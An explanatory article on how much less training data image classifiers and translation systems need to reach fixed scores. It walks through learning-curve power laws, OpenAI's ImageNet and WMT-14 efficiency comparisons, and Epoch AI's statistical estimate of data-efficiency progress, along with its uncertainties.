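# How much less training data AI systems need to reach fixed scores in image recognition and translation

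## What data efficiency means and how it is measured

Data efficiency, also called sample efficiency, is how well a learning system performs for a given amount of training data. An image classifier learns from photographs labeled with the right category, and a translation system learns from sentences paired with their translations. Both learn by adjusting millions of internal numbers, called parameters, until their outputs fit the examples. If one system needs half as many examples as another to reach the same score, it is twice as data-efficient.

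Researchers are interested in data efficiency partly because, for many tasks, large collections of examples do not exist or cost too much to make. The interest also comes from comparing AI systems with people. *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (Tucker, Anderljung and Dafoe, 2020) points out that a person can learn a new written character from a single example, and that several leading researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun, had taken the need for large amounts of data as a sign that current techniques are limited.

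### The benchmarks

Much of the research on image recognition uses ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted by what they show. The version in general use has about 1.28 million training images in 1,000 categories, plus 50,000 images for testing. Top-1 accuracy is the share of test images for which the system's first guess is the right category. Top-5 accuracy is the share for which the right category is among the first five guesses. Papers often give the error instead, which is 100 percent minus the accuracy. CIFAR-10 is a smaller collection, with 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images, each 32 pixels square, in ten categories such as "frog" and "truck".

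The standard translation tests come from WMT, an annual conference on machine translation. Its organisers release training material and new test sentences, mostly from the news, for a number of languages. The training material is largely a parallel corpus, a collection of sentences paired with their translations. The usual score is BLEU, which runs from 0 to 100. It measures what share of the single words in a system's translation, and of the runs of two, three and four words, also occur in a human reference translation. The score is the geometric mean of these four shares, reduced if the output is too short. A long-standing criticism is that a good translation scores poorly if its wording differs from the reference. But BLEU is easy to compute, and researchers have reported it for two decades, so it can be used to compare old and new systems.

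### Learning curves and thresholds

A learning curve plots performance against the amount of training data, for one method. To draw one, a researcher trains the method from the start on, say, 1 percent of the data, then again from the start on 2 percent, then on 4, and marks the test score each time. (The more familiar plot of a score climbing during a single training run is a different thing.)

There are two ways to compare the curves of two methods. One is to fix the amount of data and see which method scores higher. The other is to fix a score, called the threshold, and see how much data each method needs for its curve to reach it. The ratio between the two amounts is the data multiplier. If the old method needs 400,000 images and the new one needs 100,000, the multiplier is 4. If the time between the methods is known, the multiplier can be converted into a halving time, the time in which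 the data needed to reach the threshold falls by half. For example, an eightfold saving over six years is three halvings, so the halving time is two years.

Tucker and colleagues, who studied which companies gain when data efficiency improves, distinguish two effects. The access effect is reaching the same score with less data, which lets people with small datasets do what used to require large ones. The performance effect is reaching a higher score with the same data. They write performance as a function f(d) of the amount of data d, and an improvement as a change to that function. In the simplest version, the new method performs as the old one would with a fixed number c of extra examples, f(d + c). They suggest this form for pretraining, in which a system trains on a large general dataset before training on the benchmark task. In another version, each example becomes worth more by a factor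 a, f(a·d), for instance because someone has picked more informative examples. Both are special cases of f(g(d)), where g is any continuous, increasing function with g(d) larger than d.

Under f(a·d), the multiplier is a at every threshold, so one number describes the improvement. Under f(d + c), the multiplier shrinks as the threshold rises. Suppose c is 100,000. If the new method needs 10,000 examples to reach a threshold, the old one needed 110,000, a multiplier of 11. At a higher threshold where the new method needs 1 million, the old one needed 1.1 million, so the multiplier is 1.1 and the new method uses only about 9 percent less data.

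Real improvements have followed more than one pattern. In *Learning Curves for Analysis of Deep Networks*, Hoiem, Gupta and colleagues (2020) trained classifiers on photographs of places with and without data augmentation, here random cropping and mirroring of the training images. Augmentation had about the same effect as 1.8 times as much data across the range they tested, which closely matches f(a·d). Pretraining followed a different pattern in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, where Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021) trained language models on English text and then on Python code. They estimated how much Python a model of the same size would have needed to perform as well without the English. For one small model that saw 300,000 characters of Python, the estimate was roughly 1,000 times that amount. By their fitted formula, each tenfold increase in Python cuts this multiplier about 6.6-fold.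 Under f(a·d) the multiplier would stay constant, while f(d + c) would cut it nearly tenfold. Pretraining harmed small models trained on very large amounts of Python, so g(d) does not always exceed d.

Published benchmark results rarely show how much data different systems need to reach the same score, because nearly everyone trains on the full dataset. Google's *Revisiting the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data* (2017) observed that a 101-layer ResNet was still trained on the same set of about a million ImageNet images as AlexNet, a much shallower network whose 2012 accuracy is a common threshold in this literature. Hoiem and colleagues add that the papers that introduced the landmark designs did not examine the effect of training-set size.

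In early 2020, Tucker and colleagues knew of no compilation of how data efficiency had changed over time. *Measuring Progress in Deep Reinforcement Learning Sample Efficiency* (Dorner, 2021) has since provided one for systems that learn by trial and error, mostly in video games and simulated physics. For images and translation, the gap has been only partly filled. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020), the first published efficiency tracker, measures computation and covers data only through the number of training passes. A later statistical estimate by Epoch AI splits ImageNet progress into a part that saves computation and a smaller part that saves data. Neither records how many different images successive methods needed. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) gives a halving time in training examples for game-playing systems, but only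 a trend in computation for image classification. Without such a record, people rely on impressions, as the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel does in *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026). He thinks it is unclear whether training has become much more sample-efficient in the last few years, and credits wider and better data instead.

### The shape of the curve

What does a learning curve look like? Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, measured a good many of them at the Chinese company Baidu, using roughly 50 years of processor time. They took strong systems of the day for translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition, cut each training set into pieces that roughly doubled in size, and at every size searched for the network size that did best. Over a wide range the error followed a power law:

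error = a·D^(−b)

Here D is the amount of data, a sets the height of the curve (not the a in f(a·d)), and b sets how steeply the curve falls. On logarithmic axes the curve is a straight line with slope −b. For ResNets on ImageNet, b was 0.309 for top-1 error and 0.488 for top-5 error. For German-to-English translation, on 4.5 million sentence pairs from WMT 2016, b was about 0.128, with error measured as the share of word pieces the system got wrong. Doubling the data therefore removes about 19 percent of the top-1 errors on ImageNet but only 8 or 9 percent of the translation errors.

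Hestness and colleagues also found that better designs shift the curve down without changing its slope. In next-word prediction, two quite different kinds of network had exponents of 0.066 and 0.070. In speech recognition, the exponents were 0.299 and 0.296. They state this as a general result, but they compared designs only in those two fields. They tested only ResNets for images and only one type of system for translation.

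*Data Scaling Laws in NMT* (Bansal, Ghorbani and colleagues, 2022) provided the missing test for translation by training English-to-German systems on between 500,000 and 512 million sentence pairs. A single exponent, 0.285, fitted all three designs tested, and filtering out bad sentence pairs left the slope about the same. The slope can change, at least for the worse, because the exponent fell from about 0.28 to about 0.19 when human translations were replaced with back-translated data, which is made by having another system translate real German text into English. The curves describe log-perplexity, a measure of how improbable the correct translation is according to the system, but BLEU changed almost linearly with it, so a BLEU threshold should behave in much the same way.

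There is less evidence for image classifiers. On CIFAR-100, a dataset similar to CIFAR-10 but with 100 categories, Hoiem and colleagues found that each major design from AlexNet to ResNet reduced both the error and what they call data-reliance, the amount by which the error changes when the training set grows or shrinks. A lower curve with the same slope would produce both reductions, since cutting every error by a fifth also cuts the differences between them by a fifth. The slope could also have changed somewhat.

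The distinction matters because of what it does to the multiplier. Solving the formula for D gives the data needed to reach an error E:

D = (a/E)^(1/b)

If a new method lowers the curve's height from a₁ to a₂ and leaves the slope b unchanged, E cancels out of the ratio and the multiplier is (a₁/a₂)^(1/b) at every threshold. With b = 0.3, a 20 percent cut in a gives a multiplier of 1.25^3.33, or about 2.1. If the new method changes the slope, the multiplier depends on the threshold and is close to meaningless when quoted without it. For example, if b improves from 0.3 to 0.35 and the two curves cross at 50 percent error and 100,000 images, the old method needs about 1.01 million images to reach 25 percent error and the new one needs 725,000, a multiplier of 1.4. The multiplier rises to 1.9 at 12.5 percent error and 3.0 at 5 percent. At errors above 50 percent, the new method needs more images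 than the old one.

Converting a gain in score into a saving in data also requires choosing a value for the exponent b, and the result depends heavily on that choice. With an exponent of 0.128, the same 20 percent cut in a would have the same effect as using 5.7 times as much data, but with 0.285 the figure would be only 2.2 times. Both exponents come from translation. They differ partly because the two teams measured different kinds of error, and partly because Bansal and colleagues accounted for each network's limited capacity in their formula.

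Tucker and colleagues argue that f(d + c) lowers the value of one more training example while f(a·d) raises it, so they leave the overall effect open. On a power-law curve, both lower that value. With b = 0.3 and a multiplier of 2.1, each additional example removes about 20 percent less error than it did before.

All this applies only to the middle of the curve. Hestness and colleagues found that with fewer than about 25 images per category, ImageNet classifiers did little better than guessing. With very large datasets, they expect the error to level off at some minimum, because some test items have wrong labels or no single right answer. For example, *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020) lists pairs of ImageNet categories that are essentially duplicates, such as "sunglasses" and "sunglass", and "laptop" and "notebook". Near the minimum the curves are almost flat, so a tiny difference in score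 corresponds to a huge difference in data, and a method that levels off short of the threshold won't reach it with any amount of data. A moderate threshold such as AlexNet's accuracy avoids this, but a multiplier measured there may not hold at the scores people now want.

### What counts as data

Papers count D in four ways. The easiest to report is the number of passes, or epochs, that training makes through the whole training set, which is commonly in the dozens. A method that reaches the threshold in 45 passes instead of 90 processes half as many images. Hernandez and Brown call this data efficiency, but just as many images still have to be collected. Another way is to count distinct examples, the different images or sentences in the training set, each counted once however often training reuses it. Learning curves show this count on the horizontal axis.

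Labels often cost more than the images themselves. A count of labelled examples includes only images paired with their correct category. The equivalent in translation is a count of sentence pairs, which excludes monolingual text. Such text has no translation attached and is plentiful for any widely written language. Total data includes everything the system trained on, including during pretraining.

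The invented figures below show four ways of reaching the same ImageNet score.

| Method | Passes | Distinct ImageNet images | Labelled images | Total images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 90 | 1.28 million | 1.28 million | 1.28 million |
| Faster training | 45 | 1.28 million | 1.28 million | 1.28 million |
| Half the images, more reuse | 180 | 640,000 | 640,000 | 640,000 |
| Pretraining on 300 million unlabelled outside images | 30 | 12,800 | 12,800 | about 300 million |

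The faster method needs half as many passes as the baseline but is no better on any other measure. The method with more reuse needs twice as many passes as the baseline but half as many distinct images. The pretrained system needs a hundredth of the labels but more than 200 times the total data. A hospital that has a few thousand labelled scans and can download a pretrained network for free has good reason to care only about the number of labels. Total data is the relevant measure for judging whether learning methods now extract more from each example.

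The gap between those two counts is just as wide in practice. *SOTA in Image Classification*, a review of the top ImageNet systems, lists one with 90.45 percent top-1 accuracy that used 3 billion additional training samples, over 2,000 times the size of the ImageNet training set. *Scaling Laws for Data-Efficient Visual Transfer Learning* (2025) reports that across several image tasks, the amount of pretraining data had the largest effect on final performance, ahead of model size, while the amount of data from the task itself had a comparatively modest effect.

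## OpenAI's measurements on ImageNet and WMT-14

In May 2020, Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI published *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, which estimated how much less computation it took to train an image classifier as good as AlexNet. They compared how much computation sixteen networks from 2012 to 2019, including AlexNet, needed to reach AlexNet's score. They retrained fifteen of the networks with publicly available code. The figures for the newest, EfficientNet-b0, came from its developers.

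The amount of computation is a product of three terms:

computation = operations per image × images per pass × passes

All the networks trained on the full ImageNet set of 1.28 million images, so a newer network can reduce total computation only by using less per image or by reaching the score in fewer passes through the set.

The threshold was 79.1 percent top-5 accuracy, the score of the AlexNet that Hernandez and Brown trained themselves. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton reported 83.0 percent for the original AlexNet in their 2012 paper, *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*. Part of the gap is probably because they averaged the network's predictions over ten crops of each test image, while Hernandez and Brown used a single central crop.

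AlexNet needed about 266 quadrillion operations to reach the threshold, and EfficientNet-b0 needed about 6 quadrillion, 44 times fewer. Hernandez and Brown estimate that the computation needed halved every 16 months. Over the same seven years, Moore's law, the steady improvement in computer chips, would have made this training only 11 times cheaper. The table below breaks down the gain for each network that set a new record for low computation. A factor below 1 means the network used more operations per pass than AlexNet.

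| Network | Passes needed | Saving in passes | Saving in computation per pass | Total saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet (2012) | 90 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GoogLeNet (2014) | 8 | 11 | 0.38 | 4.3 |
| MobileNet v1 (2017) | 11 | 8.2 | 1.35 | 11 |
| ShuffleNet v1 (2017) | 24 | 3.8 | 5.5 | 21 |
| ShuffleNet v2 (2018) | 20 | 4.5 | 5.5 | 25 |
| EfficientNet-b0 (2019) | 4 | 22 | 2.0 | 44 |

The total rises with every record, but the saving in passes rises to 11 with GoogLeNet, falls to 3.8 over the next three years and then rises to 22. One reason is that small networks, such as MobileNet and ShuffleNet, do little work on each image and tend to need more passes. Size has the same effect within a single design. An 18-layer ResNet took 15 passes to reach the threshold, a 34-layer one took 9 and a 50-layer one took 8, though the 50-layer network still used more computation in total than the 18-layer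 one. A low pass count can therefore result simply from using a bigger network.

A fairer way to look for a trend in passes is to take the lowest count at each date, regardless of how much computation the network used. AlexNet needed 90 passes, GoogLeNet needed 8 in 2014, two large networks from 2016 (Wide ResNet-50 and ResNeXt-50) needed 7, and EfficientNet-b0 needed 4 in 2019. Nearly all of the fall had happened by 2014. The number of passes halved about every 19 months between AlexNet and EfficientNet-b0, but only once in the almost five years after GoogLeNet.

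Hernandez and Brown credit the overall gain, mostly on indirect evidence, to several changes, including sparser connections, automated search for good designs, and networks better sized for the target accuracy. Shrinking a ResNet-50 to suit AlexNet's level of accuracy was alone enough to cut the computation 2.1-fold. The change most clearly linked to the number of passes over the training data is batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a network during training. Its inventors had reported reaching a given accuracy with 14 times fewer operations. Normalisation adds little work per image, so the saving must have come almost entirely from shorter training.

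### Fewer passes over the same images

AlexNet processed about 115 million images in 90 passes over a training set of 1.28 million. EfficientNet-b0 processed about 5 million in 4 passes. Hernandez and Brown count this reduction as data efficiency, but the number of distinct images did not fall, because every network in the comparison trained on the full set. When OpenAI announced the results, it listed sample efficiency separately, as a measure of progress that matters when data is scarce.

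The two quantities can even move in opposite directions, as two techniques in AlexNet show. Krizhevsky and colleagues used a simpler response function for the artificial neurons, the ReLU, and found that a small test network fitted the CIFAR-10 training images six times faster with it. They also used dropout, which switches off a random half of the neurons in certain layers at each training step. Dropout roughly doubled the number of training steps, but without it the network overfitted badly, meaning that it learned peculiarities of the training images that didn't help with new ones. Measured by the number of passes, the ReLU is an improvement and dropout is a setback, even though dropout was the one that helped AlexNet make do with 1.2 million images.

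Newer networks almost certainly do need fewer distinct images. Hernandez and Brown's ResNet-50 reached 92.8 percent top-5 accuracy after its 90 passes, while AlexNet reached 79.1 percent on the same images, so ResNet-50 should be able to match AlexNet with a smaller training set. The size of that set can be roughly estimated from the power law that Hestness and colleagues measured for ResNets, which has an exponent of 0.488. The two top-5 errors are 20.9 and 7.2 percent, so the training set could be smaller by a factor of (20.9/7.2)^(1/0.488), or about 9, which leaves some 145,000 images. This is an extrapolation, and checking it requires training on subsets of ImageNet, which other researchers have done.

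### How firm the pass counts are

AlexNet's 90 passes are the least reliable number in the comparison. The threshold is AlexNet's own final score, so the model reaches it only at the end of training, however slowly it improves in the last passes. By pass 62 it had already reached 78.8 percent. Hernandez and Brown calculate that if its creators had stopped there, the total saving would have been a factor of 30 instead of 44. The computation per pass would be the same, so the whole correction applies to the number of passes. The saving in passes drops from a factor of 22 to 15.5 (62/4) for EfficientNet-b0, and from 11 to just under 8 for GoogLeNet.

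The learning rate matters even more. It sets how far each training step moves the network's parameters, and researchers normally lower it as training goes on. Hernandez and Brown's standard recipe cut it tenfold after 30 passes, and at first many of the networks reached AlexNet's score at pass 31, just after the cut. All of these networks would have shown the same 2.9-fold reduction in passes. Hernandez and Brown then replaced the sudden cuts with a smooth decline for every network except AlexNet. This often raised the measured efficiency by a factor of 2 to 4, while the final accuracies hardly changed. EfficientNet-b0's result depends on a similar adjustment. Its developers shortened the warm-up, the initial period when the learning rate climbs from a low value, from five passes to one. With the original setting, the network would still have been warming up at pass 4.

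The measured saving in data also depends heavily on the threshold. Hernandez and Brown repeated the comparison at ResNet-50's score of 92.9 percent and found that networks needed ten times less computation after about four years, a halving every 17 months. They were surprised that this was so close to the 16 months at AlexNet's level. But the number of passes through the training data fell much less. EfficientNet-b1, a larger version of b0, needed 71 passes to match ResNet-50, about 1.3 times fewer than the 90 in their ResNet-50 run, so most of the gain came from less computation per image. The reduction in passes was larger at AlexNet's level because good networks could score far higher than AlexNet by 2019, and networks that end up far above a threshold cross it early in training. Epoch AI later criticised the reliance on a single threshold and fitted a statistical model to many published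 results instead.

Hernandez and Brown suspect that their factor of 44 is too low. Researchers had tuned AlexNet for the accuracy it reached, 79.1 percent, but they had tuned the later networks for the best final score, not to pass 79.1 percent quickly. Measuring from AlexNet also leaves out AlexNet's own contribution, since older methods would have needed vastly more computation to reach the same accuracy. These are good arguments about computation, but they have little bearing on how many photographs a network needs.

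### Translation on WMT-14

For translation, Hernandez and Brown used the English-to-French test from the 2014 WMT conference (WMT-14) and two thresholds set by older Google systems. The Transformer, the design behind today's language models, matched the 34.8 BLEU score of Seq2Seq (2014) with 61 times less computation. A larger Transformer matched the 39.92 BLEU of GNMT (2016), Google's Neural Machine Translation system, with 9 times less. Hernandez and Brown used published estimates of computation rather than training the systems themselves, and asked the Transformer's developers how far into training it had passed each score. The developers said about 20 percent of the way for Seq2Seq's score and 68 percent for GNMT's.

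They did not split these gains into passes and computation per pass, but the original papers give enough detail for a rough estimate. In *Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks* (2014), Sutskever, Vinyals and Le trained Seq2Seq on 12 million sentence pairs for 7.5 passes. In *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues had 36 million pairs for the Transformer and trained it on about 25,000 French tokens (words or pieces of words) per step. It matched Seq2Seq after a fifth of its 100,000 steps, or about 500 million tokens. The full WMT-14 collection contains about 1.36 billion French words, according to *Learning Phrase Representations using RNN Encoder-Decoder for Statistical Machine Translation* (2014), so the Transformer reached this point well before the end of its first pass, after roughly 12 or 13 million sentence pairs.

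| System | BLEU threshold | Sentence pairs in training set | Passes at threshold (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seq2Seq | 34.8 | 12 million | 7.5 |
| Transformer (base) | 34.8 | 36 million | 0.35 |
| GNMT | 39.92 | 36 million | 7, plus a refinement stage |
| Transformer (big) | 39.92 | 36 million | 3.5 |

By this estimate, the Transformer needed about as many distinct sentence pairs as Seq2Seq but repeated them less. Over its 7.5 passes, each Seq2Seq network processed about 2.6 billion French words, five times as much text as the Transformer. Seq2Seq also used five networks, which accounts for another factor of five in the 61-fold reduction in computation. A single network scored only 30.59 BLEU, and Sutskever and colleagues reached 34.81 by combining the predictions of five. OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* estimates 7.3 to 8.1 quintillion operations for one network, so the 40 quintillion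 behind the 61-fold figure must cover all five. The remaining factor of a little over 2 comes from less computation per word. OpenAI aimed to get such estimates right only to within a factor of 2 or 3, so the split is approximate.

The Transformer may still have been more data-efficient than Seq2Seq. Seq2Seq's 12 million pairs were a clean selection, while the full collection includes two large sets of web text that *Learning Phrase Representations* describes as quite noisy. Assuming that training went through the collection in order, the Transformer also trained on each pair at most once before reaching 34.8 BLEU. Several passes over a far smaller set might have been enough to reach the same score. To find out, somebody would have to train it on progressively smaller corpora.

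The comparison with GNMT can't show a saving in sentence pairs either, because both systems trained on the same 36 million. The score the Transformer had to match also included an improvement that readers didn't notice. *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016) reports that GNMT scored 38.95 BLEU after ordinary training and gained the last point in a refinement stage that directly optimised a score much like BLEU. When Google had people rate translations from groups of eight such networks, the average was 4.46 out of 6 before refinement and 4.44 after it.

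The best evidence in these papers that the Transformer learns more from each sentence pair than GNMT comes from English-to-German translation, where both systems trained on roughly 5 million pairs. GNMT scored 24.6 BLEU, and the smaller Transformer scored 27.3 with about a seventh of the computation. In Tucker and colleagues' terms, this is a performance effect. GNMT would presumably have needed more pairs to reach 27.3, but there is no way to tell how many without its learning curve.

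### The public tracker

Along with the paper, OpenAI opened a public table of efficiency records on the code-sharing site GitHub, titled *Algorithmic Efficiency SOTA Submissions* (2020), where SOTA stands for "state of the art". The table covered the two ImageNet thresholds and the two translation thresholds, and anyone could propose a new record by submitting the figures and the calculations behind them. OpenAI expected that better results already existed that it didn't know about.

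The table ranked systems by computation alone, with no column for passes, images or sentence pairs. For ImageNet, OpenAI let entrants use only ImageNet's own training images and automatic alterations of them, such as cropping. A network that reached AlexNet's score with a tenth of the images would have got no credit for using fewer images unless it also saved computation. For translation, OpenAI set no limits on training data, although it said it might later sort the results into categories. An entrant could have set a record for low computation by using far more text than anyone before.

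OpenAI created the tracker on 13 April 2020, and by January 2025 nobody had changed it since 1 June 2020. It opened with twelve entries, the newest of them EfficientNet from May 2019, and none have been added. The folder meant for other people's calculations holds only a placeholder file. In one of the original entries, the computation listed for ResNet-50 and EfficientNet-b1 implies a 23-fold saving, but the table gives 10. The research group Epoch AI has taken up the general task, and its *AI software progress* now tracks how much computation better algorithms, data and training techniques save.

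## Epoch's statistical estimate for ImageNet

OpenAI's comparison couldn't show a saving in distinct images, because every network in it trained on the whole of ImageNet. Published results cover a wider range, with some networks trained on ImageNet alone and others on collections hundreds of times larger, using very different amounts of computation. In *Revisiting algorithmic progress*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) used this variation to estimate how quickly better methods have reduced the need for computation and for data. Without retraining any networks, they fitted a formula to the accuracy, training computation, training-set size and date of over a hundred image classifiers from the previous decade.

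In this estimate, data means the number of distinct images used in training, including pretraining. The number of passes over those images is part of the computation, whereas Hernandez and Brown counted it as data efficiency.

### One curve for computation and one for data

The formula multiplies two terms:

accuracy = S(p₀ + p₁·year + p₂·ln C) × S(q₀ + q₁·year + q₂·ln D)

C is the computation used in training and D is the number of training images. S(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1 as x increases. The fit sets the p's and q's so that the formula matches the published top-1 accuracies as closely as possible. Because the terms multiply, more of one input can't fully make up for a shortage of the other. If the data term is 0.9, accuracy stays below 90 percent no matter how much computation is used.

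The formula uses the year as a proxy for everything that researchers learned to do better. In the data term, one more year has the same effect as multiplying the number of images by e^(q₁/q₂). Erdil and Besiroglu call the resulting number effective data, and effective compute works the same way. In the notation of Tucker and colleagues, the data term has the form f(a·d), where a grows by the same factor every year. The formula can't represent f(d + c), the pattern Tucker and colleagues suggested for pretraining, or years in which progress sped up or stalled. Erdil and Besiroglu chose a constant rate because most of their models came from the later years, which left too few early ones to estimate each year separately.

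When both terms are close to 1, the formula resembles the power laws of the learning curves, with q₂ in place of the exponent b.

### A halving time of 28 months, very roughly

Better methods increased effective data by an estimated 37.6 percent a year and effective compute by an estimated 101 percent. The 95 percent interval is 25 to 215 percent for compute and −47 to +134 percent for data. A negative rate would mean that later methods need more images than earlier ones. Because the data interval includes zero, the results are consistent with no progress in how efficiently methods use data.

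The fitted coefficients are 0.019 for the year (q₁) and 0.063 for the logarithm of the number of images (q₂). Training on ten times as many images therefore helps as much as waiting seven and a half years for better methods. The halving time follows from the same two numbers:

ln 2 × 0.063 / 0.019 ≈ 2.3 years, or about 28 months

The 37.6 percent figure gives 22 months instead. The percentages are continuous growth rates, like continuously compounded interest. The two figures probably differ because the headline figure is an average over many repetitions of the fit, but the difference is tiny compared with the interval's width. The table below applies each rate for ten years to a method that initially needed all 1.28 million ImageNet images.

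| Rate | Data needed for a fixed score | Images needed after ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Lower end of the interval | doubles every 18 months | 140 million |
| No progress | stays the same | 1.28 million |
| Fitted coefficients | halves every 28 months | 63,000 |
| Upper end of the interval | halves every 6 months | 2 |

The upper end of the estimate cannot hold for a full decade, because it would require a network to learn 1,000 categories from two images. The fitted coefficients give a believable but rather slow pace. If the data requirement halved every 28 months, a network from late 2015, such as ResNet-50, would need around 500,000 images to match AlexNet, whereas the learning curve of Hestness and colleagues suggests about 145,000.

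### Dividing up the gains

Erdil and Besiroglu used Shapley values to work out how much of the improvement in accuracy came from using data better, which a growth rate doesn't show. Shapley values are a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among its contributors. The value of each contribution depends on what is already in place. Suppose a network scores 60 percent, and better methods alone would raise this to 70, more computation alone to 68, and both together to 84. If the methods come first, they add 10 points and computation adds 14. If computation comes first, it adds 8 and the methods add 16. The Shapley value is the average over all possible orders, which here gives 13 points to the methods and 11 to computation.

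Erdil and Besiroglu divided the accuracy gains between well-known models among four sources: methods that save computation, methods that save data, growth in computation, and growth in data. The percentages below are each source's share of the gain for five pairs of models. ResNeXt-101 is a network from 2016, and BiT-L and the two ViT models are later systems pretrained on large outside datasets.

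| Models compared | Methods that save computation | Methods that save data | More computation | More data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet to ResNet-50 | 59.7 | 5.2 | 35.1 | none |
| AlexNet to BiT-L | 35.9 | 4.9 | 47.2 | 12.1 |
| AlexNet to ViT-e | 36.0 | 5.6 | 43.6 | 14.8 |
| ResNet-50 to ViT-H/14 | 29.2 | 6.0 | 43.4 | 21.4 |
| ResNeXt-101 to BiT-L | 20.5 | 4.4 | 49.8 | 25.4 |

Across all the pairs they examined, methods that save data account for roughly 4 to 6 percent of the gain, and methods that save computation account for 20 to 65 percent. Measuring accuracy in log-odds instead hardly changed these shares. Between ResNeXt-101 and BiT-L, using more images contributed more than five times as much as using them better.

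The gap between the two kinds of method is much wider than you would expect from growth rates of 38 and 101 percent, because the fit gives data little influence on accuracy. With a coefficient of 0.063, doubling the effective data raises the data term by at most 1.1 percentage points, and by less once the curve flattens. Experiments have found much larger effects. On the ImageNet learning curve of Hestness and colleagues, doubling the data cuts a top-1 error of 25 percent by nearly 5 points. If the coefficient is too low, the shares in both data columns may be too.

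### Why the data term is so uncertain

Estimating how much an extra image helps requires networks of about the same date that trained on different numbers of images, and there are few of these. In the online discussion of *Revisiting algorithmic progress*, the researchers explained that more than half of their models used the same training set, the standard ImageNet collection. They described the data part of their result as highly uncertain.

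Developers who trained networks on more data rarely had more ImageNet-style photographs. They pretrained on larger, more varied collections and then continued training on ImageNet. An image from those collections presumably improves the ImageNet score less than another ImageNet image would, which would help explain why the coefficient is so much lower than the 0.309 that Hestness and colleagues measured within ImageNet. Erdil and Besiroglu tried adding a correction for transfer between datasets, but it did not improve the formula's fit.

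With so little data, quite different sets of coefficients can fit the published accuracies about equally well, and Erdil and Besiroglu found several such solutions that were far apart. They calculated their intervals by bootstrapping, which repeats the fit many times on random resamples of the same models and measures how much the result varies. In 2 to 5 percent of the repetitions, depending on the exact version of the formula, the fit ended up at one of the other solutions. A 95 percent interval leaves out only 2.5 percent of results at each end, so these repetitions may have widened the intervals.

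Some of the assumptions can't be checked with this dataset. Accuracy in the formula approaches 100 percent with unlimited data and computation, although the researchers think that 1 or 2 percent of ImageNet images have wrong labels. They also assumed, rather than inferred, that better methods can replace extra computation at a fixed rate. They caution against using the formula to predict the accuracy of networks with unusual combinations of data, computation and methods. A modern network trained with plenty of computation on a small fraction of ImageNet has such a combination.

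They also point out that few researchers try to make new methods work well on small budgets, and that techniques for large models often do worse than older ones when scaled down. A modern method designed for 50,000 images might do much better than the published record suggests. On the other hand, some progress on ImageNet comes from adapting to its particular images and labels, which would show up in the fit as better use of computation or data.

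Another problem with using the year as a proxy for the quality of methods is that laboratories differ in the same year, and they choose how much data to use partly based on how good their methods are. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, examined how this could bias a later regression of the same kind on language models. If the laboratories with the best methods also use the most data, the regression attributes some of the methods' effect to data and underestimates progress. If good methods lead laboratories to use less data, it overestimates progress. In simulations where data efficiency truly improved by 45 percent a year, a correlation of 0.5 between dataset size and the hidden quality of the methods lowered the estimate to 16.5 percent, and a correlation of −0.5 raised it to 93 percent. Whitfill warns that the exact sizes of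 these errors depend on how much laboratories are assumed to differ.

Whitfill also compared the regression's data exponent for language models, about 0.04, with the 0.37 found in controlled experiments, and concluded that the regression might overstate progress about ninefold. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, one of the researchers behind the language-model estimate calls this "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal". The same rough check on ImageNet compares 0.063 with 0.309, a fivefold difference that would lengthen the halving time from 28 months to about 11 years. This is too crude to be an estimate, because a different data coefficient would also change the coefficient for the year, and outside images account for some of the difference. But it suggests that progress could be much slower than estimated, whereas the comparison with ResNet-50 pointed towards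 faster progress.

The popular version of the result leaves out most of this uncertainty. Epoch published charts of the combinations of computation and data that would match well-known models at different dates, and noted in the caption that these are predictions and may extend beyond the range where the formula is valid. *4 Charts That Show Why AI Progress Is Unlikely to Slow Down* (Henshall, 2023), in *TIME* magazine, reported that better algorithms were worth a doubling of computation every nine months, and that over three quarters of algorithmic progress had made up for shortfalls in computation. It gave no interval for either figure. It added that more of the progress might go into saving data if data became the bottleneck. This is possible, but the ImageNet fit provides no evidence about it.

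### How the threshold changes the trend

Erdil and Besiroglu fitted a formula partly because they distrusted trends measured at a single score, such as OpenAI's estimate that the computation needed to match AlexNet halved every 16 months. They tested how much the choice of score matters by estimating the halving time for computation at five top-1 accuracies.

| Top-1 accuracy | Halving time for computation |
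|---|---|
| 60 percent | 7.7 months |
| 70 percent | 7.5 months |
| 80 percent | 6.7 months |
| 84 percent | 5.4 months |
| 88 percent | 0.67 months, or about 20 days |

The halving time hardly changes between 60 and 80 percent accuracy, then falls by a factor of eight between 84 and 88 percent. This helps explain why Hernandez and Brown found almost the same pace at their two thresholds, the accuracies of AlexNet and ResNet-50. Those are very roughly 60 and 76 percent top-1, both within the range where the halving time hardly changes.

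The trend speeds up near the top because older methods approach a ceiling there. An early network can reach an easy threshold with a moderate increase in computation, but it may need an almost unlimited amount to match the best recent systems. In the formula, too, a small improvement in the use of data greatly reduces the computation needed near the ceiling. Suppose the data term is 0.90, so that accuracy can't pass 90 percent, and better methods raise it to 0.91. To reach 60 percent accuracy, the computation term then has to be 0.659 instead of 0.667. To reach 88 percent, it has to be 0.967 instead of 0.978. These changes are similar in size, but the S-curve is nearly flat at the higher threshold, so the logarithm of the computation falls 12 times as much there.

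Conversely, if a network is close to the highest score it can reach with its computation, a method that saves only computation will greatly reduce the number of images it needs. A halving time for data measured at 88 percent accuracy could therefore be very short even if no method helped networks learn more from each image. This distortion is small at AlexNet's accuracy, which is far below the limit. In OpenAI's measurements, however, the number of passes fell much less at the higher threshold, so progress is not always faster at harder thresholds.

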